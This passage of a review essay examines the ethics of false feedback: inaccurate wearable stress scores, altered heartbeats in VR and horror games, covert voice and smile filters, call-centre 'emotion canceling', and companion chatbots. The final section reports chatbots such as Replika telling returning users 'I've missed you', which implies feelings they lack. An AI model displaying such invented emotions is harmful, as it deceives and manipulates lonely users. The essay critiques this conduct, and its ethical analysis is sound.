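| Runner's rating of the performance (mm on a visual scale) | 85.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 |

Finishing times did not differ significantly (p = 0.54). But runners felt readier after a good verdict than after a bad one. They also found the second kilometre easier, ran the fourth a little faster and thought they had performed better. With only 19 runners, the study could have missed a small effect on finishing times. The differences in single kilometres are weak evidence, because any of the five could have shown a difference by chance.

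The change in self-rating is the more interesting result. A runner who relies on such scores could come to believe that she runs well on days when her watch gives her a high score, and the belief would persist because the score affects how she judges each run. To find out whether the scores predict how well she runs, she would have to compare them with her times, not her impressions.

### Alarming and flattering falsehoods

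Bad news about the body can make people feel ill because they expect to, which doctors call a nocebo effect. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, warn that chatbots connected to wearable sensors could start a loop in which a false alert causes the symptoms it reports. Suppose a watch wrongly alerts a man to "high stress" while he is reading. He worries about his heart, his pulse rises, and the next reading is higher. That reading is correct, so he concludes that the first one was too.

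Lee and Calvo present this as an argument rather than an experimental finding, but some evidence supports the first step. Hollis cites a 2013 experiment in which people who saw automatic feedback about their stress reported more stress than people who saw no feedback. In Wild's experiment, the students who believed that a buzz meant rising arousal also became more anxious.

Alarming scores may not always have stronger effects than flattering ones. Among Carnes's runners, a good verdict raised self-ratings by 9.5 millimetres compared with no verdict, while a bad one lowered them by only 2.4. The run without a verdict may have been a practice run, which would make both comparisons less reliable. Gavriloff's study had no group without feedback, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from bad reports making people feel worse and how much from good reports making them feel better.

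The moral difference between falsely low and falsely high scores is clearer than the psychological one. A falsely low score harms the wearer and offers her nothing in return, so it is hard to imagine why she would agree to it outside research. A falsely high score might give her a better day, but it can be more dangerous because of how she acts on it. If she slept for four hours and sees a sleep score of 92, she may drive to work with slow reactions, whether or not she feels rested, and she has no reason to look for an error. A false score of 22 might lead her to go to bed early or call her doctor, and either could reveal the mistake.

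True information can sometimes reassure people without this risk. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which people with insomnia became less anxious about sleep when a motion sensor showed that they fell asleep sooner than they thought. A company that wants to comfort poor sleepers should look for accurate information that would reassure them before it considers showing them false information.

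### Commercial scores that promise too much

Most people who get a false stress score get it from an ordinary product whose maker did not intend to deceive them. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared a watch's stress scores with how stressed its wearers said they felt. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for three months, and four times a day their phones asked them to rate "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, and movement. The company behind the formula has not published enough detail for others to reproduce it.

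Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, a one-point rise in self-reported stress was associated with a rise of only 0.49 points in the watch's score. A student who went from no stress to the maximum would therefore gain about three points, while Garmin's bands for low, medium and high stress are each 25 points wide. Many students had higher scores when they felt less stressed. The researchers tried 15 ways of matching the readings to the answers, and the link was weak in all of them. The watch did better on sleep, as the hours it recorded were clearly related to how well students said they had slept.

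This does not prove that the stress scores are wrong. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, points out that a heart can beat faster from fear, excitement or sexual arousal. Rehfeldt (2025) reports in *Smartwatch Stress Scores Rarely Match Reality, Researchers Say* that Fried's own watch registered stress during a happy conversation with a friend at a wedding. If "stress" means bodily arousal, that reading may have been accurate. But few people at a wedding would use the word that way, and this difference in meaning confused several users in *Data Engagement Reconsidered*. Fried also doubts that researchers should call wearable data "objective" (Leiden University, 2025).

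Carnes knew that the runners' scores were invented, whereas a watchmaker may believe in its formula. The watchmaker is then less blameworthy, but the wearer is no better informed. She is worse off than the runners in one respect, because a researcher can tell them afterwards exactly which scores were false. A company that has never compared its scores with people's feelings cannot tell a customer which past readings to disregard.

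Ignorance also stops being an excuse once the company has read a study like Siepe's and knows that the score is only weakly related to how most wearers feel. If it then keeps advertising the score as a guide to their feelings, it is knowingly misleading them.

The company could fix much of this by changing its wording. Lee and Calvo suggest replacing "you are stressed" with "heightened arousal detected" and then asking users whether the cause was exercise, a meeting, excitement, anxiety or something else. They also want users to be able to correct the label. With both changes, users would decide what the sensor's pulse reading means.

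They also propose that a system should show vaguer information when it detects that the user may be anxious. This is less convincing because it relies on the system to recognise anxiety, which stress scores do badly. Such a system might hide the figures from someone who is dancing happily and show them in full to someone who is terrified but has a steady pulse.

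## Altered heartbeats and pretended emotion sensing in games and virtual reality

False feedback seems easier to excuse in entertainment than in a health device. People check a stress score to find out how they are, while someone in a virtual haunted house wants to be frightened and may not care how the designer does it.

The oldest technique is to play a racing heartbeat on the soundtrack, unrelated to the player's own. With a pulse sensor, a designer can play back the player's actual heartbeat faster or slower than it is. A developer can also skip the sensor and falsely tell players that the game responds to their emotions.

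Players have reason to believe a game that claims to sense their emotions, because some games do respond to the body. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (Lin, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 virtual- and augmented-reality systems that use bodily data to represent emotion. Games and entertainment were the most common use. In one of these systems, HeartFortress, enemies slow down when the player's heart rate is high and multiply when sweat readings suggest that the player's excitement is fading. Ninety percent of its players noticed changes in the number of enemies, and 70% noticed changes in their speed.

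### Heartbeats faster than the player's own

In *Effects of Manipulating Physiological Feedback in Immersive Virtual Environments* (2018), Dey, Chen and colleagues tested whether altering the heartbeat people hear and feel in virtual reality changes their emotions. Nineteen people, 17 of them men, visited five virtual scenes designed to make them happy, anxious, afraid, disgusted or sad. The heartbeat they heard and felt either matched their own or had its rate shifted by 15% or 30%. Sun and colleagues summarise the results.

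| Shift in the heartbeat | What a player with a pulse of 80 would hear | Emotions that increased |
|---|---|---|
| 30% slower | 56 | Interest, excitement |
| 15% slower | 68 | Interest, excitement |
| 15% faster | 92 | Interest, excitement, scariness, nervousness, fear |
| 30% faster | 104 | None reported |

Overall positive and negative feelings, heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the versions. The standard form of the questionnaire lists 20 emotions, so if the researchers tested each one, about one would look significant by chance. Scariness, nervousness and fear also overlap so much that they are close to a single result. Sun and colleagues add that averaging the ratings across all five scenes may have mixed different effects. If the heartbeat made the frightening scene worse and the happy scene better, those effects would be hard to detect in the average.

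Oddly, the fastest heartbeat was not the most frightening. Players may have stopped believing it, but a study of 19 people is too small to show whether they did. Designers can also alter the heartbeats that players hear from one another, as Dey, Chen and colleagues (2019) did in *Sharing Manipulated Heart Rate Feedback in Collaborative Virtual Environments*, but this misleads players about someone else rather than about themselves.

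In *Emotion Hacking VR (EH-VR)*, Ueoka, AlMutawa and Katsuki (2016) wanted the user's real heart rate to follow a false one. The user wheels herself in a wheelchair through a virtual space made of human body parts, where many eyes stare at her. A sensor on her ear measures her pulse, and a loudspeaker under her feet plays it as a heartbeat. The heartbeat is her own at first, but partway through, the software switches to a false rate that climbs above her real one. Because the early beats are accurate, she has good reason to trust the false ones.

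At an exhibition in Macau, 125 people tried the system, and the average heart rate of the 121 with usable recordings rose by 21%. But they were also pushing a wheelchair, and when eight people took the same tour with a game controller, the rise was 8%. Neither group was compared with people given a true heartbeat, so the staring eyes may have caused most of the rise. Ueoka and AlMutawa (2019), in *Emotion Hacking VR*, later compared three ways of calculating the false rate and used the most effective one in an exhibition at the Fukuoka Asian Art Museum. They concluded that the rise in visitors' real heart rates affected their fear. Because they compared only false heartbeats, their comparison couldn't show whether a true one would have worked as well.

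Hearing a heartbeat that matches their own might increase players' arousal. Sun and colleagues describe a simulated fire evacuation with 108 participants, in which one version tied the sound of a heartbeat to the player's real heart. Players' skin conductance was higher in that version than in an otherwise identical one.

An artificial heartbeat may also work without deceiving users about its source. In *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave eight students an information sheet explaining the procedure, then had them do rapid mental arithmetic with and without a wrist vibration at 120 beats a minute. Their heart rate averaged 84 beats a minute with the vibration and 77 without it. Their anxiety averaged 38 with the vibration and 32 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The study was very small and did not test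 a vibration with a different rhythm for comparison, so the vibration may simply have been annoying. Still, the results give horror game designers little reason to think that players must believe the heartbeat is their own.

*The Effects of False but Stable Heart Rate Feedback on Cybersickness* proposes playing a steady false heartbeat to people in virtual reality to relieve the sickness that headsets can cause. This needs a stronger justification than using a false heartbeat to scare players, because feeling sick is a good reason to take the headset off. If the false heartbeat makes a player feel less sick without reducing the underlying sickness, she may keep the headset on too long.

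### A game that players only thought was adapting

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, tested the effect of falsely telling players that a game adapts to them. Twenty-one people played two 20-minute rounds of *Don't Starve*, in which a character gathers supplies and avoids monsters. The researchers told them that in one round an "adaptive AI" would fit the world to their skill, but the game generated both worlds at random.

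Players were more immersed in the round with the imaginary AI, scoring 119.9 on a scale from 31 to 155, compared with 111.9 in the other round (p = 0.011). They also mistook many events in the game for signs of the AI. After not chasing a spider on the first night and being attacked by three on the second, one player concluded that the game had changed its tactics. Eleven players thought the AI had made the game harder, and the other ten thought it had made the game easier. All 21 were surprised to learn that the AI did not exist.

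People who compare two rounds will look for differences, and some may want to please the researcher. Denisova and Cairns therefore ran a second study, in which 40 new players each played one round and only half of them heard about the AI. Those who did were again more immersed (124.2 against 116.0, p = 0.019). It is less clear whether they enjoyed the game more, because Denisova and Cairns write that they did but report a higher average for the other group (4.60 against 4.25 out of 5), and the difference was not significant.

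The imaginary AI supposedly responded to players' skill and choices, so these studies are only an indirect guide to games that pretend to read emotions. The relaxation game with Andrew, the office worker, is a closer comparison, and its players mildly agreed that a recording reflected their own state. HeartFortress players may well have noticed real changes, but together the experiments suggest caution about figures like those for that game, because some players perceive adaptation where there is none.

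Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, tested the effect of telling players that a game adapts to them separately from the effect of the adaptation itself. In a 90-second shooting game, half of 120 players had a timer that secretly sped up or slowed down to suit their performance, and half had an ordinary one. In each group, a third were told nothing about adaptation, a third were told that the timer adapted, and a third were also told how. Players who got the full explanation were more immersed than those who were told nothing. Those who were told only that the timer adapted scored more points, averaging 408 against 336, so the claim affected how people played as well as their questionnaire answers. In a second game, with 60 players, the claim still increased immersion after 20 minutes.

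The real adaptation also increased immersion, whether or not players knew about it. In the shooting game, its effect was about twice as large as the effect of telling players about adaptation (0.164 against 0.082 on a standard measure of effect size), and neither effect weakened the other. A developer can therefore get both benefits by building the feature and describing it truthfully, and lying would save only the cost of building it.

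### What players agree to

A designer might reasonably ask why a false heartbeat should be any different from a magic trick or a horror story. People pay magicians to deceive them and would feel cheated by one who explained every trick during the show. Horror audiences pay to be frightened by things they know aren't there.

A player can know that a horror game is fiction and still be deceived about her own body. Suppose she hears a heartbeat as she walks down a haunted corridor. If she thinks it is a sound effect, she has no false belief about herself. But if she is wearing a pulse sensor, she will probably think that the sensor is reading her heart. If the game then plays a false rate of 104 beats per minute, she can believe that her heart is beating that fast. She agreed to the fiction when she bought the game, but not to being misled about her heart rate, and she may keep the false belief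 after she takes off the headset.

Magic is a better comparison than horror because magicians do deceive people about real things, such as which hand holds the coin. But the audience knows that anything a magician claims on stage may be false. The word "magician" on the poster gives them general notice of this, whereas people ordinarily expect a sensor to be accurate. There are still limits to what a magician may lie about. A volunteer knows it is part of the act when he takes her wrist and announces that her pulse has revealed her card, but she may well see a doctor if he quietly tells her that her pulse is irregular.

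*Eternal Darkness*, a horror game from 2002, sometimes pretended to delete the player's saved games or turn down the television's volume. These tricks went beyond the story by misleading players about their real equipment, and they could cause real alarm. A few seconds later, the game showed that nothing had happened. I think most buyers of a horror game would accept such a trick, largely because the game reveals it before anyone acts on it. That reason doesn't apply to a false heartbeat that the designer never reveals.

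### One horror game in four versions

A player in a game might spend four minutes walking through a corridor, hearing a heartbeat of 92 beats per minute while her own pulse is 80. Whether the designer has wronged her depends on what she has been led to believe about the sound and on who she is.

#### No claim about the source

If the player wears no sensor, the heartbeat is part of the soundtrack and deceives nobody. If she wears one, the designer can't avoid responsibility by leaving the source unstated, because he can predict that she will think the heartbeat is her own. The case resembles Kant's example of packing a bag so that others will conclude you are going on a journey. An easy remedy is to make clear that the heartbeat is the character's, for instance by having him clutch his chest and complain about it. If Wang's results hold up, the sound could still quicken the player's pulse.

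#### A general notice

Before the player puts on the sensor, the game displays a notice: "This game measures your pulse. Some of the heartbeats you hear and feel will not match it." She can keep the altered heartbeats or switch them off.

When a notice warns players that a game may give them a false heartbeat, and they choose to play, the deception is authorised. This approach suits a game better than a calming wristband, because a player can do without her real pulse reading for four minutes, while a wristband wearer may need hers at any moment over months of use. The notice also tells the player not to use the game to check her heart. The approach comes close to meeting Korsgaard's test, which asks whether the deceived person could agree to how she is being treated, provided the developer doesn't hide the notice in the terms of service.

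#### A false claim on the packaging

A game's box might say "Reads your fear and adapts to it" when the strap inside has no working sensor. Denisova and Cairns call it malicious to sell a game by claiming features it lacks, and they expect this to damage the developer's reputation.

The comparison with magic fails for claims on a game's box, because the person reading them in a shop is still deciding whether to buy the game. She may be choosing between it and one whose developer paid for a real sensor. Her agreement to be fooled inside the story doesn't cover what the developer said to sell it to her.

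A player who pays for a game that senses fear does not get what she paid for if the game only pretends to sense it. The developer might reply that the claim makes the game more immersive, so she still gets something for her money, and the evidence on adaptive AI suggests this could be true. But any added immersion comes from suggestion, which costs the developer nothing to supply. If the game ends by telling her she was "calmer than 80% of players", she also leaves with an invented fact about her own character, which she may repeat for years.

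#### Children and people prone to panic

A nine-year-old may know that a game's monster is pretend and still trust the heart-rate strap on his wrist. A parent's consent to let him be frightened doesn't help him understand that the heartbeat is false. A written notice isn't much use either if he forgets it once the game becomes frightening. For children, designers should use the version in which the heartbeat obviously belongs to the character.

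Someone prone to panic attacks may fear the racing heart itself, so knowing that the scene is fictional is little comfort. In 1988, Anke Ehlers and colleagues reported on anxiety induced by false heart-rate feedback in patients with panic disorder. A vague notice that "some effects may be altered" leaves out the detail such a person needs to decide whether to take part. Players should be told that the heartbeat may be faster than their own. They also need a quick way to stop it, since some people will not know that they are prone to panic until the experience has begun.

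The same sensation can have a place in treatment. Lin and colleagues describe *Drop the Beat*, a system for people with panic disorder that combines controlled exposure to frightening scenes with a simulated heart beating in the user's hand. Patients who choose this have a reason to face a pounding heart, and the exposure is meant to help them cope with it, whereas neither is true of players who simply bought a ghost story.

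### What a notice would cost in enjoyment

Designers may fear that a notice would ruin the effect. Denisova and Cairns wrongly predicted that players would be less immersed the more they knew about how the timer adapted. But those players were learning about a real adaptation, which is very different from being warned that what they hear may be false.

The exhibition in Macau is more relevant. The programme entry by Ueoka and colleagues had "False Vibrotactile Biofeedback" in its title and explained that the false heartbeat would be faster than the visitor's own. Visitors' hearts still sped up. Many of them may never have read the programme, though, so this is only weak evidence that a notice need not spoil the experience, and it doesn't measure how much a notice might weaken it.

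A studio could fairly cheaply measure how much the notice reduces players' fear and enjoyment in the corridor. It would play the false heartbeat of 92 beats per minute to two groups, show the notice to only one, and ask both groups to rate their fear and enjoyment.

Even if the players who saw the notice enjoyed the game somewhat less, the case for secrecy would be weak. They would lose only part of the thrill of a corridor, whereas the student who dreads seminars might be unable to speak without her wristband. A false heartbeat in a game usually does less harm than one in a health device, but the designer also has less benefit to weigh against that harm.

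### Telling players afterwards

A designer who wants to keep the surprise could reveal the trick when the player leaves the corridor. The screen could plot her real pulse alongside the heartbeat she heard and mark when the two began to differ. Some players would enjoy this as much as the corridor.

Telling a player afterwards that the heartbeat was altered corrects her belief about her heart and lets her decide whether to play that way again. It can't make up for not asking her the first time, even if she is delighted. A general notice before play and a precise explanation afterwards therefore work better together than either does alone. The notice can leave out when the heartbeat will change.

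As in a research debriefing, developers should immediately explain exactly what was false. Even then, a player who decided in the corridor that she can't cope with horror may still believe it after seeing the graph. Telling her that her real pulse had barely changed, if that is true, could help.

Disclosure helps less once the deception has done harm. A buyer misled by the packaging needs a refund as well as the truth, and learning that the heartbeat was fake can't undo a panic attack.

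## Filters and signals that misreport another person's feelings

A player who dislikes a game's false heartbeat can take off the headset, but a speaker may never find out that a filter has changed their voice on its way to a listener, and so may never have the chance to object.

Voice filters can change the sound from a microphone and play it back within about 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for ordinary conversation. The change can be very small. In *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018) lowered the pitch of voices by less than a third of a semitone (from 200 hertz to about 197, for example) and adjusted their resonance to make them sound calmer. Face filters can be just as subtle. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) used a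 filter that tracks features such as the mouth, bends them into a slightly bigger or smaller smile, and redraws the colours and textures to match.

A person using a voice filter can be in one of three positions. The examples below come from a survey in *The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2022).

| The user's position | Example | Who may be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker whose voice sounds different to others | A waiter sounds more cheerful and earns bigger tips | The customers |
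| Listener who hears others differently | A call-centre operator hears angry customers as calmer | The operator, if she doesn't know about the filter, and the customers, who think she can hear their anger |
| Speaker who hears their own altered voice | A patient retells a traumatic event and hears a less anxious voice | The patient |

### Whether people approve

Guerouaou and colleagues wrote 24 vignettes, two versions each of 12 scenarios. Each of the 303 participants read 12 vignettes. About half imagined using the filter themselves, and the rest imagined talking to someone who used it. They rated how acceptable each use was on a scale from 1 to 9.

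| Use of the filter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Everyone involved knows about it | 6.49 |
| The user hides it from other people | 6.08 |
| A doctor or coach hides it from the user | 3.3 |

Participants preferred medical uses (6.7) to uses that enhanced ordinary abilities (6.2). They were more willing to accept a filter that reduced anxiety (6.8) or anger (6.5) than one that added a smile (6.3). They also found it more acceptable to change how a user sounds than to change what a user hears. Imagining themselves rather than someone else as the user made no significant difference to their answers.

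The low rating for deceiving the user is the most useful result for the ethics of false feedback. Most participants rejected the deception even after reading that secrecy would make the filter more effective. This counts against the argument, common among providers, that users would approve of a helpful deception if they understood it. Participants may have objected partly to the device itself, an earpiece and a piece worn at the throat. Fitting someone with those under false pretences sounds worse than switching on a hidden setting in a video call.

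The rating of 6.08 for deceiving other people is much weaker support for doing so. Participants were French residents with an average age of 25.7, mostly students, and 70% had a degree. They judged short descriptions of a filter that always worked, which is different from discovering that a relative has been using one on you. They also disagreed with each other. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.9, so if the ratings followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants were on the disapproving side of the midpoint. Someone who hides a filter from the people she talks to cannot avoid using it on those who would mind.

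Even unanimous approval in a survey would not be consent from the people in a real conversation. A survey is worth doing before building anything because it can show which uses people are likely to resent, but it can't show that their resentment would be unjustified or that a use they tolerate is fair.

Guerouaou and colleagues go further, concluding that "there currently is no social obstacle to the massive deployment" of voice filters in Western societies, but a sample made up mainly of French students can't support that. The paper lists a company, Alta Voce, among its authors' affiliations. According to *The technology making voice calls more cheerful*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, Alta Voce grew out of publicly funded research on voice alteration. The technology has been tested with more than 2,000 call-centre agents, and the company's co-founder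 says it can improve sales per hour. This commercial connection is a reason to want a survey by researchers who don't have one, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong.

The survey also relied on deception. The researchers told participants that a French start-up had commissioned it and that their answers would decide how the company used its device, which did not exist.

### What altered signals do to people

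#### An argument in a calmer voice

Costa and colleagues asked 27 dating couples to argue over Skype about a real disagreement. One partner in each couple heard their own voice through headphones, either unaltered or made calmer. The other partner always heard the unaltered voice. Compared with an earlier neutral conversation, average anxiety rose in every group except the people who heard themselves sounding calmer, whose anxiety fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. None of them noticed the filter, though one thought their voice might be getting lower because they were falling ill.

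The evidence is limited. Problems with the heart-rate recordings left only 24 couples. The filter had no significant effect on the nine other emotions measured, and people did not rate the conversations as more positive. The analysis also did not show a difference between the filter's effect on the people who heard it and its effect on their partners.

That last result may mean that the filter affected both partners. A heart-rhythm measure used to estimate stress was lower in couples with the calmer voice, including in the partners who heard nothing altered. Costa and colleagues suggest that people who heard themselves as calm began to act more calmly, and their partners responded. If so, the partner has little to complain about, because the gentler behaviour was real. But a man who hears himself as calm also loses a cue that he is being harsh. If he goes on speaking sharply and wonders why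 his girlfriend is upset, his false impression of himself harms her.

In a second experiment, 22 people debated with a recording that they thought was another participant. They felt more powerful when they heard their own voices lowered by 5.5%, nearly a semitone. Everyone noticed this larger change, which suggests that a filter can work on people who know it is there, though these participants did not know what it was for. Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers’ own emotions when they are self-attributed*, found that a voice changes speakers' feelings only if they take it to be their own. The two results are compatible if a speaker can know that software has deepened her voice and still hear it as hers. Costa and colleagues say that anyone using such a filter outside the laboratory should always know its purpose and how it works.

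#### Smiles on a first date

Arias-Sarah and colleagues recruited 31 single people, who each had four video dates lasting four minutes. On every date, software made each person's smile bigger or smaller, and neither person was told. People saw their date's altered face but not their own.

Participants were most attracted to each other when the software had enlarged both smiles. They also thought a date with an enlarged smile liked them more. Yet they did not rate those dates as smiling significantly more, and the researchers concluded from participants' later answers that nobody had consciously detected the filter. This comes close to influence that bypasses judgement, because a woman who decides she would like to see a man again can't allow for a filter if she doesn't know it has affected her.

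The dates were real in that participants could contact each other afterwards. If a man smiles warmly but the software flattens his smile, and his date decides that he isn't interested, he has lost a chance because of an expression he never made. The researchers explained the filter to everyone at the end and said that it could account for anything uncomfortable in the conversations. But before that, to find out whether people had noticed the filter, they said that some participants had had natural conversations, when in fact every date was altered.

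The company behind a dating app would have an obvious reason to enlarge everyone's smiles and no clear reason to tell users afterwards. Arias-Sarah and colleagues call covert control over how third parties see each other "the most dystopic scenario" for such filters, and acknowledge that this is the scenario they studied.

Filters can also harm people outside the conversation. If a job applicant secretly uses a smile filter in a video interview and gets the job because of it, another applicant loses out. Renier, Shubham and colleagues (2024), in *A deepfake-based study on facial expressiveness and social outcomes*, animated photographs of 159 people so that they seemed to be listening to a job interview question. The 823 observers rated the faces as more competent when they smiled, nodded and looked at the viewer than when they did none of these (3.54 against 2.80). The comparison exaggerates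 what a smile filter could do, since few candidates look away throughout an interview.

#### A partner's heartbeat

*Influences of heart rate feedback and autistic traits on affective mindreading* (Bögl, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) tested a false signal about someone else's body. Participants in a gambling game heard what was supposedly their own or their partner's heartbeat and rated how that person felt. In some rounds, the researchers secretly sped up the heartbeat. A faster heartbeat made people rate their partner's feelings more negatively, whether the partner had won or lost, but did not change how they rated their own. The effect was weaker in people with more autistic traits.

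One explanation is that people judging themselves have other evidence, including their real heartbeat, whereas the sound was the only bodily information they had about their partner. This other evidence does not always protect them, since false heartbeats have changed people's view of their own feelings in many experiments. But people may be even easier to mislead about someone else's feelings.

Many systems now share people's bodily signals. In *Shared User Interfaces of Physiological Data*, Moge, Wang and Cho (2022) reviewed 64 studies of such systems, which were most often for play or remote communication. They cite an earlier review which found that most of these systems give people little chance to revise their data before others see it. Lin and colleagues describe bodily data as a way to avoid the biases in what people say about themselves. If users also think of it that way, they may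 believe a false heart rate over the word of the person it misrepresents.

Dey and colleagues have altered the heartbeats that people share in virtual reality. Imagine two friends, Ana and Ben, in a virtual haunted house. Ana's heart is beating at 80 beats per minute, but the game plays it to Ben at 104. He stays close to reassure her and later tells their friends that she was terrified. Ben may have accepted a notice that some heartbeats would be false, but the false belief is about Ana, so the designers need her agreement too. She might let the game frighten Ben with a made-up heartbeat but still refuse to let it misreport her own.

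### Softening angry callers

In Japan, customers' harassment of staff is called *kasuhara*. SoftBank (2024), the Japanese telecoms company, announced that an idea from its in-house venture programme had led it to develop "emotion canceling" for call centres. According to *SoftBank AI will soften complaining customers' voices for BPOs*, project leader Toshiyuki Nakatani was inspired by a news report on harassment and imagined the shouting in the voice of a cartoon character.

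The commercial version, SoftVoice, went on sale on 2 February 2026. According to SoftBank (2026), the software analyses features such as pitch and intensity during a call and makes an aggressive tone calmer without changing the words. It can also play automated warnings to abusive callers in up to three stages, suppress background noise and record calls. From October 2026, Japan requires companies to protect staff from harassment by customers, which gives them a new reason to buy the software.

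SoftBank reports that the filter lowered an index of perceived anger by more than 30%, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling times. Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) reports instead that it reduced employees' "mental burdens" by over 30%. These claims differ because a caller can sound much less angry while still insulting the operator, and eight hours of insults may be almost as exhausting in a pleasant tone.

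#### What the caller doesn't know

A filter that hides the anger in a caller's voice is meant to protect the operator. If she knows it is on, it doesn't deceive her about the caller's mood, although she may forget how much anger it is hiding. The caller, however, falsely believes that she can hear how he feels.

SoftBank defends the filter by saying that it changes only the tone and doesn't censor complaints, but tone can carry much of the meaning. If a customer says "Oh, wonderful, thank you so much" through gritted teeth, software that smooths out his tone turns a complaint into a compliment. The deception can also change what the customer does, which is Cowie's test for harmful deception. If the operator responds mildly because she hasn't heard his fury, he may conclude that she doesn't care and shout louder.

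An official at SoftBank told reporters that harassment is often hard to tell from a legitimate complaint, so removing only the upsetting element is effective. This is a sensible reason not to cut callers off, but it also means the filter will soften the voices of callers who have every right to be angry, such as a widow whose bank keeps writing to her dead husband.

Telling callers about the filter would be easy, and it would still soften what the operator hears. A false pulse, by contrast, may stop working once the wearer knows about it. Callers are used to hearing that a company may record them, and the same message could add that staff may hear a softened version of their voice. Lee, Nam and Lee (2024), in *Supporting Interpersonal Emotion Regulation of Call Center Workers via Customer Voice Modulation*, say that developers should consider informed consent, because analysing the emotion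 in a customer's voice can invade privacy. A message alone gives a customer little choice if only that company can restore his electricity, so the company should also offer him another way to complain, such as in writing.

#### When anger is a warning

A filter built to make angry callers sound calm may do the same to frightened ones, because fear, like anger, can make a voice loud and high. Suppose a frightened man phones a gas company for the third time that day and shouts, "It's still there!" If the filter removes the fear from his voice, the operator might think he means a mistake on his bill and ask for his account number when she should be asking whether he can smell gas.

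One argument for voice filters is that people also respond to tone when they shouldn't. Guerouaou and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors handling emergency calls responded more urgently to mock patients with more dominant-sounding voices. The doctors thought these patients had more urgent medical problems. A filter that made everyone sound equally calm could stop loud customers from getting better treatment than timid ones, but it would remove the useful information in a voice along with the misleading part.

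Lee and colleagues interviewed 12 call-centre workers. Most saw the need for a system that automatically adjusts the volume, and one said that high-pitched voices hurt her ears. But several worried about misreading customers. One pointed out that anger is sometimes a response to what the worker has said, and that hiding it could cause unnecessary conflict. Another wanted the system to show in some other way what was going on.

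The researchers then played recordings of an actor complaining aggressively to 13 people, none of whom had worked in a call centre. Removing the rise and fall of the voice, which made it sound robotic, significantly reduced the listeners' stress. Lowering the pitch of the robotic voice also gave a significant reduction compared with the original recording, but this combination changed their impression of the caller's emotion the most. With the robotic voice alone, listeners still recognised the anger fairly well but reacted to it less strongly. The study was small and used recordings instead of live calls. If the result holds up, a company can spare its operators some of the stress without hiding the caller's anger.

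A robotic voice is also less deceptive than a natural-sounding calm voice, since no operator would mistake it for the caller's own. The cartoon voice that Nakatani first imagined had the same advantage. A company that prefers a natural voice could display a warning, such as "caller sounds very upset", and let the operator hear the original by pressing a button.

To review a call fairly, supervisors also need the original recording to compare with the softened one. The caller may seem to have had no reason to be dissatisfied if they hear only the softened version. But supervisors who hear only the original may blame the operator for being casual with a plainly desperate man, although she never heard him sound that way.

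#### Whether the operator can refuse

Government Technology's *How might an ‘emotion-canceling’ AI help call center workers?* describes an earlier version of SoftVoice that operators could switch on with one click. According to another report, they could also choose among several replacement voices. Giving operators this control is good, because an experienced operator may calm callers faster when she can hear exactly how angry they are. Lee and colleagues also recommend letting workers turn the filter on and off and choose which features of the voice it changes.

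An off switch gives a call-centre operator a real choice only if her employer doesn't punish her for using it. Managers might send the worst callers to people with the filter on, or shorten their breaks because the work is supposedly easier now. Guerouaou and colleagues foresee that once people can use filters to control signs of stress in their own expression, others may blame them for not doing so. Similarly, an operator who turned her filter off and broke down after a week of abuse might be told it was her own fault.

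Companies could also use the filter as a substitute for better protection, such as letting operators end abusive calls so that they don't have to listen to them at all. If a company installs the filter and then expects an operator to stay on the line longer, it has used her protection to get more work out of her.

The same technology can alter the operator's voice instead. Guerouaou and colleagues suggest transforming a tired operator's voice to reduce aggression in call-centre conversations, which might spare her some abuse. But a company that makes her sound cheerful to sell more phone contracts misleads the customer about her mood and benefits from the deception itself. She may be glad not to have to fake cheerfulness for eight hours, or she may hate having it added to her voice, so her employer should ask her before using the filter.

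## Robots and chatbots that display emotions

A machine that displays a feeling may not have one, whereas a filter that softens an angry caller's voice hides a feeling he really has. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a woman who had decided after an exam to give up Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. When she logged back in several years later, the chatbot's greeting included "I've missed you."

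That greeting comes close to false feedback in the strict sense. Such chatbots normally compute a reply only when a message arrives, so nothing in the app missed her while she was away, and its makers know that. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, an evaluation of five popular companion apps, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) note that Replika's "diary" and memory features reinforce the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed. A robot's smile is harder to classify because it conveys no definite claim and may mean only that the robot is ready.

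### What the charge of deception assumes

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* that people who call these robots deceptive assume that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not. He thinks these assumptions come from conditions that people rely on in any emotional exchange. For example, a woman who comforts a crying friend takes for granted that he isn't tricking her, that he is sad and that he is a person.

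Coeckelbergh argues that existing robots can't intend anything, because intention requires consciousness, and that their designers usually want to make communication easy rather than to fool people. Even an intended illusion may be harmless, like a children's film in which rabbits talk. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus instead on the person deceived. They argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Even under the narrower definition used here, a designer deceives lonely users by keeping lines that the designer has learned make them think the robot loves them.

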